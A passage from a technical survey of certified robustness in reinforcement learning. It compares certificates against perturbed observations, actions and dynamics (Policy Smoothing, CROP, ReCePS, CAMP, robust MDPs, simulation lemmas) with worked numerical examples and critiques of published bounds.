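The smoothed agents also did far better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose for these tasks or the attack was weak. Their attack averaged the Q-values over 128 noise samples, but a smoothed agent acts on a single sample. An observation that changes which action has the highest average Q-value may therefore not change the action the agent takes.

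The Atari games also needed some randomness of their own, so they occasionally repeated the agent's previous action. Without this randomness, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, so no observation attack could lower its score.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has 21 points. The guarantee for the smoothed agent was no longer better than the undefended agent's reward under attack. The formula allows for an environment in which one early error spoils all later rewards. In Pong, little carries over from one round to the next except the paddle positions and the ball's momentum, so an attacker who needs a budget of b to win one round needs about b√21, or 4.6b, to win 21 of them. The certificate does not reflect this, because it needs noise in proportion to the total budget, and the agent tolerates no more noise in a long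 game than in a short one. Proving that the rounds are nearly independent could allow a stronger guarantee.

### Other bounds from the same noise

Wu and colleagues also bound the total reward in CROP, but with a per-step budget ε, which over H steps allows a combined norm of at most ε√H. Their first bound, for the expected return, uses the fact that smoothing limits how steeply the mean return can fall:

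expected return under attack ≥ mean noisy return − (J_max − J_min)/σ · √(2/π) · ε√H,

where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. For a game with a reward of 0 or 1, a 95 per cent win rate and ε√H = σ, this guarantees only 0.15, compared with 0.74 from Policy Smoothing. The steepest possible slope is actually half the one in the formula, but even that would give only 0.55.

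Their second bound applies to a percentile of the return. The median return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile of the noisy returns without an attack, where p′ = Φ(−ε√H/σ). When ε√H = σ, this is the 16th percentile. This bound was much tighter than the first in the experiments. It is the Policy Smoothing formula with B = ε√H, written in another form.

The adaptive lemma of Kumar and colleagues justifies CROP's percentile bound against an adaptive attacker, although CROP's own proof treats the perturbations as one fixed sequence. This answers the objection from Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, that CROP covers only attackers who do not adapt.

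Mu and colleagues take a different approach, which compares the distribution P of noisy episodes without an attack to the distribution Q with one. They measure the difference by an f-divergence, D(Q‖P) = E_P[f(Q/P)], where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. This is zero if the distributions are identical. An attack of limited size can raise the divergence only to some limit d, so the lowest expected reward among all distributions within d of P is a valid lower bound. There are infinitely many such distributions, but the search reduces to a convex problem in two numbers:

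maximize ν(η − E_P[f*(η + d − G/ν)]) over ν > 0 and η,

where G is the total reward of an episode and f*(x) is the maximum of xy − f(y) over y > 0. Any ν and η give a valid bound, so a poor solution costs tightness but not correctness. Mu and colleagues choose the two numbers using 1,000 episodes and then estimate the expectation from 10,000 more, with 99 per cent confidence.

For ℓ₂ budgets, they report higher certified returns than Policy Smoothing in Cartpole and Freeway, especially at larger budgets in Freeway. The calculation was also faster in Cartpole, taking 0.016 seconds per budget instead of 0.039. But the tightness result rules out a better formula for this noise and budget. They argue that the new bound is always at least as good by treating the probabilities of exceeding the reward thresholds as weights that add up to 1. The argument fails because the probability of exceeding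 the lowest threshold is already 1, so the sum is greater than 1.

The reported gain may come from coarse thresholds in the comparison, different handling of sampling error, or the value used for the lowest reward. An attack can make rare failures common, so the calculation needs the lowest possible reward. If it used the lowest reward in the sample instead, the certified return would be too high.

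For ℓ₁ budgets, Mu and colleagues use the total variation distance. Between two Gaussian clouds of standard deviation σ whose centres are ε apart, this distance is

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

The paper prints the distance as 2Φ(ε/(2σ²) − 1), but the 1 should be outside the bracket and σ should not be squared. At ε = 0 the clouds are identical and the distance is 0, but the printed formula gives 0.32. With σ = 1 and ε = 4 it gives 1.68, although the distance can't exceed 1. For any σ up to 1 the printed value is too large, which would make a certificate weaker but not false. For larger σ it can be too small, and a certificate based on it could be false. The mistake may be only typographical. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), which builds on ReCePS, proves the standard formula.

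Even with the right formula, the ℓ₁ certificate guarantees nothing beyond what Policy Smoothing already does. The ℓ₂ norm of a perturbation is never larger than its ℓ₁ norm, so a certificate for an ℓ₂ budget of ε also covers every attack with an ℓ₁ budget of ε. For a 95 per cent win rate and ε = σ, Policy Smoothing guarantees a win rate of 0.74, while the total variation bound guarantees only 0.95 − 0.38 = 0.57. The wider framework is more useful for disturbed actions, which Policy Smoothing does not address.

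### Returns that vary from episode to episode

An expected return can hide occasional disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify the exponential utility

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)], with β < 0,

which is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance when β is near zero. A more negative β penalizes variable returns more. For example, an agent that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability has a mean of 1, but with β = −1 its utility is only 0.57.

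Li and colleagues bound this utility with the same two-number optimization that Mu and colleagues use. For ℓ₂ budgets, they could also have used Policy Smoothing, which bounds the probability of every reward level and therefore tightly bounds any utility that rises with the reward.

They assume that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. This loses no generality for ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ budgets, because the adaptive lemma shows that a first-step attack is the worst case. But they state their framework for every ℓₚ norm with finite p ≥ 1, and above p = 2 an attacker can gain by spreading the errors over several steps. For example, if each observation is a single number and the errors over 100 steps can have an ℓ₄ norm of at most 1, an attacker can disturb one observation by 1 or all 100 by about 0.32. The second attack has an ℓ₂ norm of about 3.2, compared with 1 for the first, so a certificate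 that considered only attacks on one observation would be too optimistic. The experiments used only ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ budgets.

### Training for a higher certified return

The tightness result applies to a given policy's rewards under noise. The same formula gives a better certificate for a policy that earns more reward under the same noise, and policies can be trained to do so.

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that the usual training with noisy observations is not designed to increase the certified radius. CAMP adds a penalty when the highest and second-highest Q-values are too close under noise. Applied directly to an ordinary DQN, this penalty made the Q-values too high and destabilized training. CAMP therefore trains two networks. A reference network learns the Q-values in the usual way, and the main network learns to choose the same actions while keeping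 the gap wide. Wang and colleagues then certify the main network with Policy Smoothing using 10,000 episodes, so the approximations in the training objective do not affect the certificate's validity.

CAMP's largest gain was in the five-frame version of Cartpole. With σ = 0.4, its certified return was double that of ordinary training on noisy observations for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also did better at every noise level in Highway, a driving simulation, but its gains in the Atari games were smaller. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most tasks, for example 28 GPU hours instead of 13 for one-round Pong.

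The smallest gap between the top two Q-values in the Cartpole episodes was exactly zero for the ordinary agents. For CAMP it was larger in most runs, but at most about 0.0002. At the step with the smallest gap, a tiny error could change the action, so a guarantee of action consistency for the whole episode would fail, but the return certificate was still informative.

The certified budgets are very small for images. The larger of the two noise levels in the Atari experiments was σ = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At this noise level, a policy with a 95 per cent chance of winning is guaranteed only a 5 per cent chance if every pixel of a single frame changes by 1/255. CAMP can raise the 95 per cent, but it does not change how quickly the guarantee falls as the changes grow.

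Li and colleagues changed training in a different way, by making the agent itself averse to risk. They trained policies with various values of β on Cartpole, Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft on a pad) and a problem of deciding when to repair a machine. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified return, even when the certificate was for the ordinary mean. In Lunar Lander the bound improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and then fell at −0.8.

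The repair problem, in which a repair costs 2 before the machine breaks down and 5 afterwards, suggests why. The best policy is to repair once wear passes some threshold. A risk-averse agent sets a lower threshold, so a worn machine is well past it and a small error in the measured wear is less likely to change the decision. But if the threshold is too low, the agent pays for unnecessary repairs.

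Li and colleagues found the advantage of risk-averse training mainly at large budgets, where the Lunar Lander results are hard to interpret. The Lunar Lander experiments used noise with σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, the guaranteed probability of an outcome that has probability 0.95 without an attack is below 1 per cent, so any valid bound is close to the lowest possible return. At larger budgets, differences between policies mostly reflect how bad their worst episodes are, and are weak evidence of how well the policies resist attack.

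### Searching every possible trajectory

CROP's third reward bound uses information about the environment that Policy Smoothing doesn't need. The environment must be deterministic, and the certifier must be able to run it from any state. The bound applies to the same smoothed policy as CROP's per-step certificates. Wu and colleagues extend the certified radius of a single action to a series of radii. If the attacker's perturbation is smaller than the first radius, the policy still takes its best action. If it is smaller than the second, the policy takes one of its two best actions, and so on. For example, if the first two radii at a state are 0.02 and 0.06, an attacker with a per-step budget of 0.03 can only make the policy take the best or second-best action there.

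The search starts with a budget of zero and a single trajectory. It repeatedly raises the budget to the next radius at which a new action becomes possible, follows the new branches to the end of the episode, and takes the lowest total reward of any branch as the new bound. The bound therefore stays at the unattacked reward until the budget reaches the smallest radius on the trajectory, then falls in steps, whereas a Policy Smoothing bound starts to fall as soon as the budget exceeds zero.

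For several agents and a wide range of budgets, the bound equalled the reward the agent earned under a PGD attack, so it could not be improved. In Freeway, RadialRL, which trains a network to limit its worst-case loss, had the best certificates. In Pong, the search gave a nonzero guarantee only for small budgets and little smoothing noise. Some agents with the same reward under attack had very different certificates, so testing with attacks alone would not have revealed the difference. The main obstacle is still the number of branches. Wu and colleagues reduce it by discarding branches that cannot lower the bound and by reusing earlier results.

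### What the attacker may see

In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) introduce CAROL, which uses a learned model of the environment to certify the total reward. They write that some earlier certificates rely on simplifying assumptions, such as random rather than adversarial perturbations. They also call CAROL the first method to certify whole episodes with continuous states and actions, although Kumar and colleagues had already done so for Mountain Car.

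If the first criticism refers to Policy Smoothing, it is wrong about the attacker. The defender adds the randomness, while the adaptive attacker may choose the worst perturbation at each step.

But the order of moves does favour the defender, because the agent draws its noise after the attacker chooses the perturbation. Suppose an agent wins a one-step game if the total offset in one measurement is between −1.96σ and 1.96σ, which happens 95 per cent of the time without an attack. An attacker with B = σ who can't see the noise lowers this to 83 per cent by pushing in either direction. If the attacker saw the noise first, it could always push towards the nearer edge, and the agent would win only 66 per cent of the time. This is below the certified 74 per cent, so the guarantee would not hold against such an attacker.

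The certificate applies to errors caused by a crooked camera or a sticker on a road sign, because these disturb the observation before the software adds noise. It does not apply to malicious code on the robot's computer that reads the noise and then alters the observation, or to an attacker who can predict the random number generator's output.

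## When the action carried out differs from the action chosen

The certificates in the last two sections cover errors in what the agent observes, but not action perturbations, such as those caused by the robot arm's worn motor. Action perturbations take several forms. In the table, a is the action the policy chooses and ã is the action the environment receives.

| Form | Action carried out | Example |
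|---|---|---|
| Occasional replacement | Another action b, with probability α | A sudden push |
| Bounded additive error | ã = a + δ, with every component of δ at most ε in size | An imprecise motor |
| Changed gain | ã = (1 + δ)a | A worn motor that delivers four fifths of every torque (δ = −0.2) |
| Saturation | ã = a, cut off at −m and m | A weak battery that caps the torque |
| Delay | ãₜ = aₜ₋d | A slow link between computer and motor |

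The "actuator" that carries out the chosen action can be a person. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends medication to patients who may forget a dose, refuse it or take too much.

### Replaced actions and added errors

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) defined two MDPs in which an adversary interferes with the policy's actions. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the environment carries out the policy's action a with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action b with probability α. In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), it always carries out the mixture (1 − α)a + αb. In both cases, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return against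 its worst-case adversary. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to sudden pushes and the NR-MDP to a constant force, such as extra weight on the robot.

Suppose torques range from −1 to 1, α is 0.1 and the policy chooses 0.5. In the PR-MDP, the motor delivers 0.5 with probability 0.9 and may deliver −1 the rest of the time. In the NR-MDP, it always delivers a torque between 0.35 and 0.55.

The PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some NR-MDPs only a random policy is optimal. One example is a one-step task with α = 0.5 where the reward is the square of the torque delivered. If the policy always chooses the same torque, the adversary chooses the opposite one and the reward is 0. If the policy chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the adversary does not see which, the expected reward is at least 0.25.

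For a small PR-MDP, Liu and colleagues give a formula for the exact worst-case return of a fixed policy:

V(s) = (1 − α) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + α minₐ Q(s,a),

where Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the expected V at the next step. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. If the policy's action has a Q-value of 10 and the worst action has a Q-value of 0, then with α = 0.1 the state is worth 9. When the transition rule is known, the result is a return certificate. It is easier to compute than the worst case under observation attacks, because the adversary picks from a short list of actions and there is no ball to search.

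When the transition rule is unknown, Liu and colleagues' algorithm, ARRLC, estimates it from simulated episodes and keeps upper and lower bounds on the worst-case return. Both bounds hold with high probability, and Liu and colleagues call them policy certificates. The method needs a table of all states and actions, and the number of episodes needed to guarantee a nearly optimal policy grows with the cube of the episode length.

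In a PR-MDP, chance determines when the adversary acts. Suppose a car is crossing a bridge and a wrong turn at one particular step would send it over the edge. With α = 0.1, the worst-case probability of a crash at that step is 10 per cent. An attacker who can replace only one action, but can choose when, will crash the car every time.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, study additive errors. In their action-adversarial MDP, an adversary sees the state and adds an error δ to the action, with no component of δ larger than ε. The goal is again the policy with the highest expected return against its own worst adversary. To evaluate a policy, they define a Q-function for continuing attack by the equation

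Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ min over δ of E[Q(s′, a′ + δ)] ],

where a′ is the policy's next action. Nie and colleagues prove that repeated application of the right-hand side converges to the true worst case.

### Robust training without a certificate

An exact solution of either model would certify the return, but neither group solves its model exactly for neural networks, so their neural-network policies have done well in tests but have no certificate. Nie and colleagues train a network to approximate Q and search for the worst δ with projected gradient descent, which may not find it. Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges for the PR-MDP when every calculation is exact. They call the neural-network version a heuristic, and for the NR-MDP it searches only deterministic policies, although the best policy may be random.

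Nie and colleagues compared PPO with OA-PPO, a version trained on their worst-case Q-function, in three simulated walking tasks. How well OA-PPO performed depended on the test.

| Task | Training | No attack | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 2,964 | 2,429 | −114 |
| Ant | OA-PPO | 3,135 | 2,588 | 523 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 1,473 |
| Hopper | OA-PPO | 3,413 | 3,379 | 2,575 |
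| Walker2d | PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 1,319 |
| Walker2d | OA-PPO | 4,705 | 4,650 | 1,936 |

In Walker2d, random errors reduced the ordinary PPO policy's reward by about 1 per cent, while the strongest attack reduced it by about 70 per cent. A policy that passes a test with random motor noise may therefore be far from safe against the worst errors of the same size.

Tessler and colleagues tested their policies with randomly drawn replacement actions and with changed body masses. In most tasks, both kinds of robust training beat ordinary DDPG, even without disturbance. Nie and colleagues got much worse results from the same two methods. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the better method scored 1,461 without an attack, while TD3, an improved version of DDPG, scored 9,745. The settings may explain part of this gap, since Tessler and colleagues tuned theirs on Hopper and warn that those settings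 may not suit every task. Their PR-MDP policy also did worse than an ordinarily trained one at balancing an inverted pendulum.

### Observation attacks reach fewer actions

An attacker who perturbs observations can only make the agent take actions that the policy chooses somewhere in the ball around the true state. Wang and colleagues describe a simple attack that tries to make the agent select the action with the lowest Q-value instead of the correct one. It works only if some observation in the ball leads the policy to that action. An attacker who controls the motor, however, can carry out the worst action even if the policy would never choose it.

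For instance, if a policy's torque stays between 0.42 and 0.48 for every observation in the ball, no observation attack within the ball can produce a torque of 0.35, but a motor error of 0.1 can. Even a policy with certified action consistency at every step may fail at the first motor error, because the certificate covers only the policy's output and the error occurs afterwards.

However, a guarantee against action errors can also cover observation attacks. If any allowed observation error changes a deterministic policy's action by at most U, then every allowed observation attack has the same effect as some additive action error of size U or less. A return certificate against all such action errors therefore also holds against these attacks. The limit U must hold at every state the robot might reach, so the average limits that Zhang and colleagues reported for Walker2d and Hopper would not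 be enough.

### Certifying a limited number of altered actions

Mu and colleagues' method ReCePS bounds the return using the distance between attacked and unattacked episodes. They extended it to attacks that alter actions, and they describe the result as the first certificate for an l₀ budget on actions. Under this budget, the attacker can choose up to k steps and replace the action at each with any other available action.

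The certificate applies to a randomized policy. At each step, the agent takes its best action with probability 1 − e and one of the other N − 1 actions with probability e/(N − 1) each. To measure how far an attack can shift the distribution of episodes from P to Q, Mu and colleagues use the Rényi divergence of order β,

D(Q‖P) = 1/(β − 1) · log E_P[(Q/P)^β].

Each altered step adds at most a fixed amount to this divergence, so k altered steps add at most k times that amount. An optimization like the one for observation attacks then finds the lowest expected reward within that divergence from the unattacked episodes.

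A case with two actions, left and right, shows how this works. Suppose the best action at some step is left. Without an attack, the agent goes left with probability 1 − e and right with probability e. If the attacker swaps the choice before the agent adds its noise, these probabilities change places. The ratio of attacked to unattacked probability is e/(1 − e) for left and (1 − e)/e for right. The average of its square over unattacked episodes is

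c = (1 − e)²/e + e²/(1 − e).

The steps the attacker leaves alone have a ratio of 1. The environment's own probabilities cancel, as they do in Policy Smoothing, so over an episode with k altered actions the average squared ratio is at most cᵏ. This also holds if the attacker decides as it goes along which actions to alter. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

P(failure under attack) ≤ √(cᵏ · p_fail),

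where p_fail is the probability that the noisy policy fails without an attack. This is the bound for order β = 2. If e = 0.3, then c is about 1.76. A policy with p_fail = 0.01 then fails with probability at most 0.13 after one altered action and 0.41 after five. At nine, the bound exceeds 1 and is empty. With e = 0.1, c is about 8.1 and the bound is empty at three.

These figures are loose. From the same information, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the exact worst case. In that case, failures occur in the episodes where the noise has most often made the swaps the attacker wants.

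| Altered actions | e = 0.3, Cauchy–Schwarz | e = 0.3, exact | e = 0.1, Cauchy–Schwarz | e = 0.1, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | empty | 0.99 |
| 9 | empty | 0.54 | empty | above 0.99 |

Other orders of the divergence can close part of the gap. As the order β grows, the bound approaches p_fail · ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ. With e = 0.3, this limit is 0.02 for one altered action, which matches the exact value. For five altered actions it rises to 0.69, which is worse than the bound for β = 2. Mu and colleagues tune β to get the best certificate.

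More noise makes the attack less effective, but it also makes the policy worse. With e = 0.3, the agent takes about 60 unintended actions in a 200-step episode, and few policies would still succeed 99 per cent of the time. At e = 0.5, c is exactly 1 and no attack has any effect, because the two actions are equally likely at every step whichever one the policy chooses. Having more actions weakens the certificate. With six actions, as in Pong, a noise level of 0.3 gives each wrong action a probability of only 0.06, and c rises from 1.76 with two actions to 8.4.

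The main experiment used Cartpole, which has two actions. Mu and colleagues certified policies with noise levels of 0.16 and 0.3 against up to ten altered actions, and the policy with more noise was more robust. They also attacked the policies by altering an action whenever the gap in value between the best and worst actions exceeded a threshold. At a noise level of 0.16, c is 4.4, so with p_fail = 0.01 the Cauchy–Schwarz bound would guarantee nothing at four altered actions.

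In these experiments, the noise always selected the worst action, whereas the theorem spreads the noise evenly over all the actions except the best. The two are the same in Cartpole, which has only two actions. With three or more actions, noise that always selects the worst one gives the actions in between zero probability. If an attack makes the agent take one of these, the resulting episode could not have occurred in the tests, and the divergence is infinite for β above 1.

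### Who moves last

The factor c assumes that the noise acts after the attacker, but the theorem doesn't state this order. Suppose an agent loses whenever its first action is wrong. With e = 0.3, noise alone makes it lose 30 per cent of its episodes. If the attacker swaps the choice before the noise acts, the noise swaps it back 30 per cent of the time, so the agent loses 70 per cent of its episodes, which is within the Cauchy–Schwarz limit of 73 per cent. If the attacker instead overrides the final motor command, the certificate is false, because the noise can't undo the change and the agent loses every episode.

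The noisy test episodes still provide some evidence about overrides, because the noise sometimes produces the same wrong action that the attacker would choose. With two actions, this happens with probability e at each step, so k overrides can raise the failure probability to at most p_fail/eᵏ. For p_fail = 0.01 and e = 0.3, this bound is 0.03 for one override, 0.11 for two and 0.37 for three. For four it exceeds 1 and so gives no information. With e = 0.5, the bound for one override is 0.02, although an attacker who changed the action before the noise was applied could do no harm.

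Unlike most observation errors, action errors usually occur after the noise is added, because a worn motor or jammed gear changes the action after the software has finished. The stronger guarantee fits an attacker who corrupts the policy's choice inside the computer, before a protected component adds the noise.

For additive errors, what the attacker knows matters more than whether it acts before or after the noise is added, because a + noise + δ is the same in either order. If the attacker cannot see the current noise, the Policy Smoothing formula of Kumar and colleagues also works for Gaussian noise on the motor command. But motor faults persist, and an error of 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps has a total ℓ₂ norm of 3.2. A useful guarantee would need noise of at least about that size, which would overwhelm a torque that ranges from −1 to 1.

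### Motors with the wrong gain

A gain error multiplies the command, so the resulting change in torque depends on the exact torque the policy sends, including any noise. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) studies gain errors that stay fixed for a whole episode. Each motor's output can be up to 30 per cent too strong or too weak in Hopper and HalfCheetah, and up to 50 per cent in Ant.

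Ayabe and colleagues began with policies trained offline, on a fixed set of recorded expert runs. Such training keeps a policy close to the recorded actions, because the data contain no evidence about other actions. A motor that delivers 70 per cent of its torque needs commands about 1.4 times as large as before, and these may lie outside the recorded range. They therefore trained the policies further in simulation, under gain errors chosen by a search method called differential evolution to do as much damage as possible. On the scale below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

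| Task | Training | No error | Random gain errors | Adversarial gain errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline only | 111.1 | 62.9 | 13.7 |
| Hopper | Further adversarial training | 84.3 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline only | 96.6 | 75.0 | 12.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Further adversarial training | 89.7 | 73.8 | 55.3 |
| Ant | Offline only | 119.9 | 86.6 | −21.0 |
| Ant | Further adversarial training | 130.0 | 99.6 | 91.6 |

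The further training improved robustness because it included gain errors. In Hopper, a policy given the same amount of further training without them scored only 16.7 under adversarial errors. In Ant, disturbing a larger share of episodes when the policy was doing well and a smaller share when it struggled raised the adversarial score to 118.5.

These results are again tests, not certificates, since the search may have missed the worst combination of gains. In principle, a certificate for additive errors would also cover gain errors. If torques lie between −1 and 1, a 30 per cent gain error changes a torque by at most 0.3. But the additive set also contains errors that no gain change could cause, such as a torque of 0.3 from a motor commanded to apply none, so a policy could withstand every gain error and still fail to earn such a certificate.

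### Saturation and delay

Ayabe and colleagues point out that their method needs a new formulation to handle saturation or delay, because saturation imposes a nonlinear limit and delay changes the timing between actions and their effects. A larger command, the usual remedy for a weakened motor, has no effect once the motor saturates. For example, a motor at 70 per cent strength needs a command of 1.14 to deliver a torque of 0.8, which is impossible if the maximum command is 1.

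With a delay of d steps, the current state and action no longer determine the next state, because it depends on a command the policy sent d steps ago. The standard fix for a fixed, known delay is to include the last d commands in the state. Treating the delay as an additive error is much cruder. If the command has just switched from 1 to −1, the error is 2, which is the motor's whole range, and trying to certify a policy against errors that large would be hopeless.

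Control theory offers certificates for neural-network controllers when a model of the machine is available. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) start from a known linear model, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where x is the machine's state and u is the controller's command. They enclose the input-output curve of each unit in the network between two straight lines, then search for an energy-like function of the state that falls at every step. If the search succeeds, the machine returns to its target state from every starting point inside a certain ellipsoid.

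A second theorem allows for time delays and for parts of the machine that are modelled only roughly. Yin and colleagues apply their method to the sideways motion of a car with uncertain actuators. They also cite earlier analyses that use similar straight-line bounds for saturation in linear systems. Such bounds fit saturation well because a motor that caps torque at 0.5, with commands between −1 and 1, always delivers between half and all of the commanded torque.

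Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, prove stability near a target state for delays of any length. For example, a quantity x that changes at the rate −2x(t) + x(t − τ) settles at zero however long the delay τ is, because its current value pulls it towards zero twice as strongly as its value τ seconds ago pushes it away. A quantity that changes at the rate −x(t − τ) is corrected only by its delayed value, so it settles when τ is small but swings ever more widely once τ exceeds about 1.6 seconds.

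The method requires a linear machine whose delayed influences are never negative, which rules out the second example. If only the motor command arrives late, this condition means that the machine must already be stable without the controller, so it excludes tasks like balancing a pole. Where the condition holds, the test is orders of magnitude faster than a method based on the work of Yin and colleagues, and it certifies some cases that the slower method cannot.

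Two other studies deal with timing. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) estimates the set of safe starting states when sensor readings reach the controller at irregular intervals. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) computes a set that contains every state the system could reach, and uses it to prove that a collision-avoidance system is safe even though the human following its advice reacts late. These proofs concern stability or safety, not reward, and all of them need a model of the machine.

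A review of control methods, *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), lists what a certificate should state when the actuator has limits: the largest command and the fastest change the actuator can follow, how long it may stay saturated, and whether the guarantee applies to the computed command or to the one the machine receives. By this distinction, every certificate of action consistency applies to the computed command. Saturation can also weaken the guaranteed property. In one of the review's examples, a controller designed to reach its target exactly by a set time could be guaranteed only to come within a stated distance of it by then.

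## Changed dynamics and the growth of errors in the closed loop

A certificate against dynamics perturbations needs a set of possible transition rules. For a robot arm that lifts cups, the set could contain one rule for each cup weight between 100 and 400 grams. The guarantee is a lower bound on the policy's return under the worst rule in the set.

A certificate that covers changes to the transition rule always requires some knowledge of the environment. Policy Smoothing needs none because the environment's probabilities cancel, but they don't cancel when the rule changes. An arm that lifts a light cup in all of 10,000 test episodes may drop a heavy one every time, and we can't tell from those tests whether it will. The certifier therefore needs more information, such as a limit on how much the rule can change, equations for how weight affects the motion, or tests with other cups.

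### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP has a set of transition rules instead of a single one. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) builds this set around the training simulator's rule. At each state and action, the next state may follow any distribution whose KL divergence from the simulator's is at most ε. If the simulator gives the arm a 5 per cent chance of dropping the cup at some step, then with ε = 0.01 the worst rule in the set raises this to about 8.4 per cent.

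The adversary chooses the worst distribution separately for every state and action, a property called rectangularity. The worst-case value of a fixed policy then satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [R(s,a) + γ min over p of Σₛ′ p(s′)V(s′)],

where p ranges over the allowed distributions for s and a. As with observation and action attacks, solving this equation gives a return certificate if the states are few enough to list and the simulator's probabilities are known.

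Rectangularity makes the calculation easy but admits rules that no cup could produce. For example, the adversary may make the cup heavy whenever the arm moves left and light whenever it moves right. A certificate against the rectangular set is still valid for a cup of fixed but unknown weight, but it may be far too pessimistic.

### How a small change adds up over an episode

Suppose that, for every state and action, the changed distribution of the next state is within total variation distance η of the original, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. We can compare one episode under each rule, with the same policy and the same starting state. While the two episodes are in the same state, we can match them so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. After t transitions they have separated with probability at most ηt. The next reward can differ by at most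 1, and only if they have separated, so the expected returns over H steps differ by at most

η(0 + 1 + 2 + ⋯ + (H − 1)) = ηH(H − 1)/2.

With η = 0.001, the policy can lose up to about 5 of a possible 100 at H = 100, and up to about 500 of a possible 1,000 at H = 1,000. Making the episode ten times as long raises the limit on the loss by a factor of a hundred.

Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas, because they limit how wrong a return estimated in an imperfect simulator can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets new probability go astray at every step, until more than all of it has done so. Only episodes that are still together can separate. At least a fraction (1 − η)ᵗ of them are together after t transitions, so the loss is at most

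H − (1 − (1 − η)ᴴ)/η.

| Steps | Highest possible return | Simple limit on the loss | Tight limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 49,995 | 9,000 |

Lobel and Parr's example shows that this limit cannot be improved. In one environment, a robot stays upright forever and earns a reward of 1 at each step. In the other, it falls with probability η at each step, and once it falls it never gets up and earns nothing more. A certifier who knows only η cannot rule out the second environment, just as one who knows only the win rate cannot improve on Policy Smoothing. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a tighter analysis of the same quantities is impossible, so better results must come from training the simulator differently.

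For physical systems, total variation is often the wrong measure. In a deterministic simulator, making a cup one gram heavier always leads to a slightly different next state, so the total variation between the two transition rules is 1, the largest possible, and the KL divergence is infinite. Random noise helps only a little. If the arm's next position varies with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, η = 0.001 allows the average position to shift by only 0.025 millimetres. A limit in centimetres or degrees on how far the next state can move is more natural, but the certifier must then work out how such errors grow or shrink from step to step.

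### When the bound grows faster than the error

Consider a cart at distance s from a mark, with a policy that tries to halve the distance at each step. Its sensor has an error e between −0.5 and 0.5, so

a = −0.5(s + e) and s′ = s + a.

Substituting the action gives s′ = 0.5s − 0.5e. If the possible states span a width w, the possible next states span 0.5w + 0.5. If the starting state is known exactly, the width grows from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and never exceeds 1.

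Interval bound propagation first computes an interval for the action, of width 0.5(w + 1), and then adds it to the interval for the state as if every state could occur with every action. The next state interval therefore has width 1.5w + 0.5, and after n steps the width is 1.5ⁿ − 1.

| Steps | True width | Width from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 6.6 |
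| 10 | 1.00 | 56.7 |

The interval calculation includes cases where the cart is far to the right and the policy pushes it hard further right, which the policy would never do. Suppose the cart starts at the mark and earns a reward while it is within 2 of the mark. The cart actually always stays within 0.5, but the intervals extend beyond 2 at the fourth step, and from then on the method can't guarantee any reward.

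Here one line of algebra removes the problem. When the policy and the dynamics are both neural networks, the certifier can instead bound each network above and below by linear functions of its input. This keeps part of the link between state and action but takes more computation.

### CAROL: following a box through a learned model

CAROL, the method of Yang and colleagues, carries out this kind of calculation for several steps in a row. Since the true transition rule is unknown, it trains a neural network alongside the policy to predict the next state.

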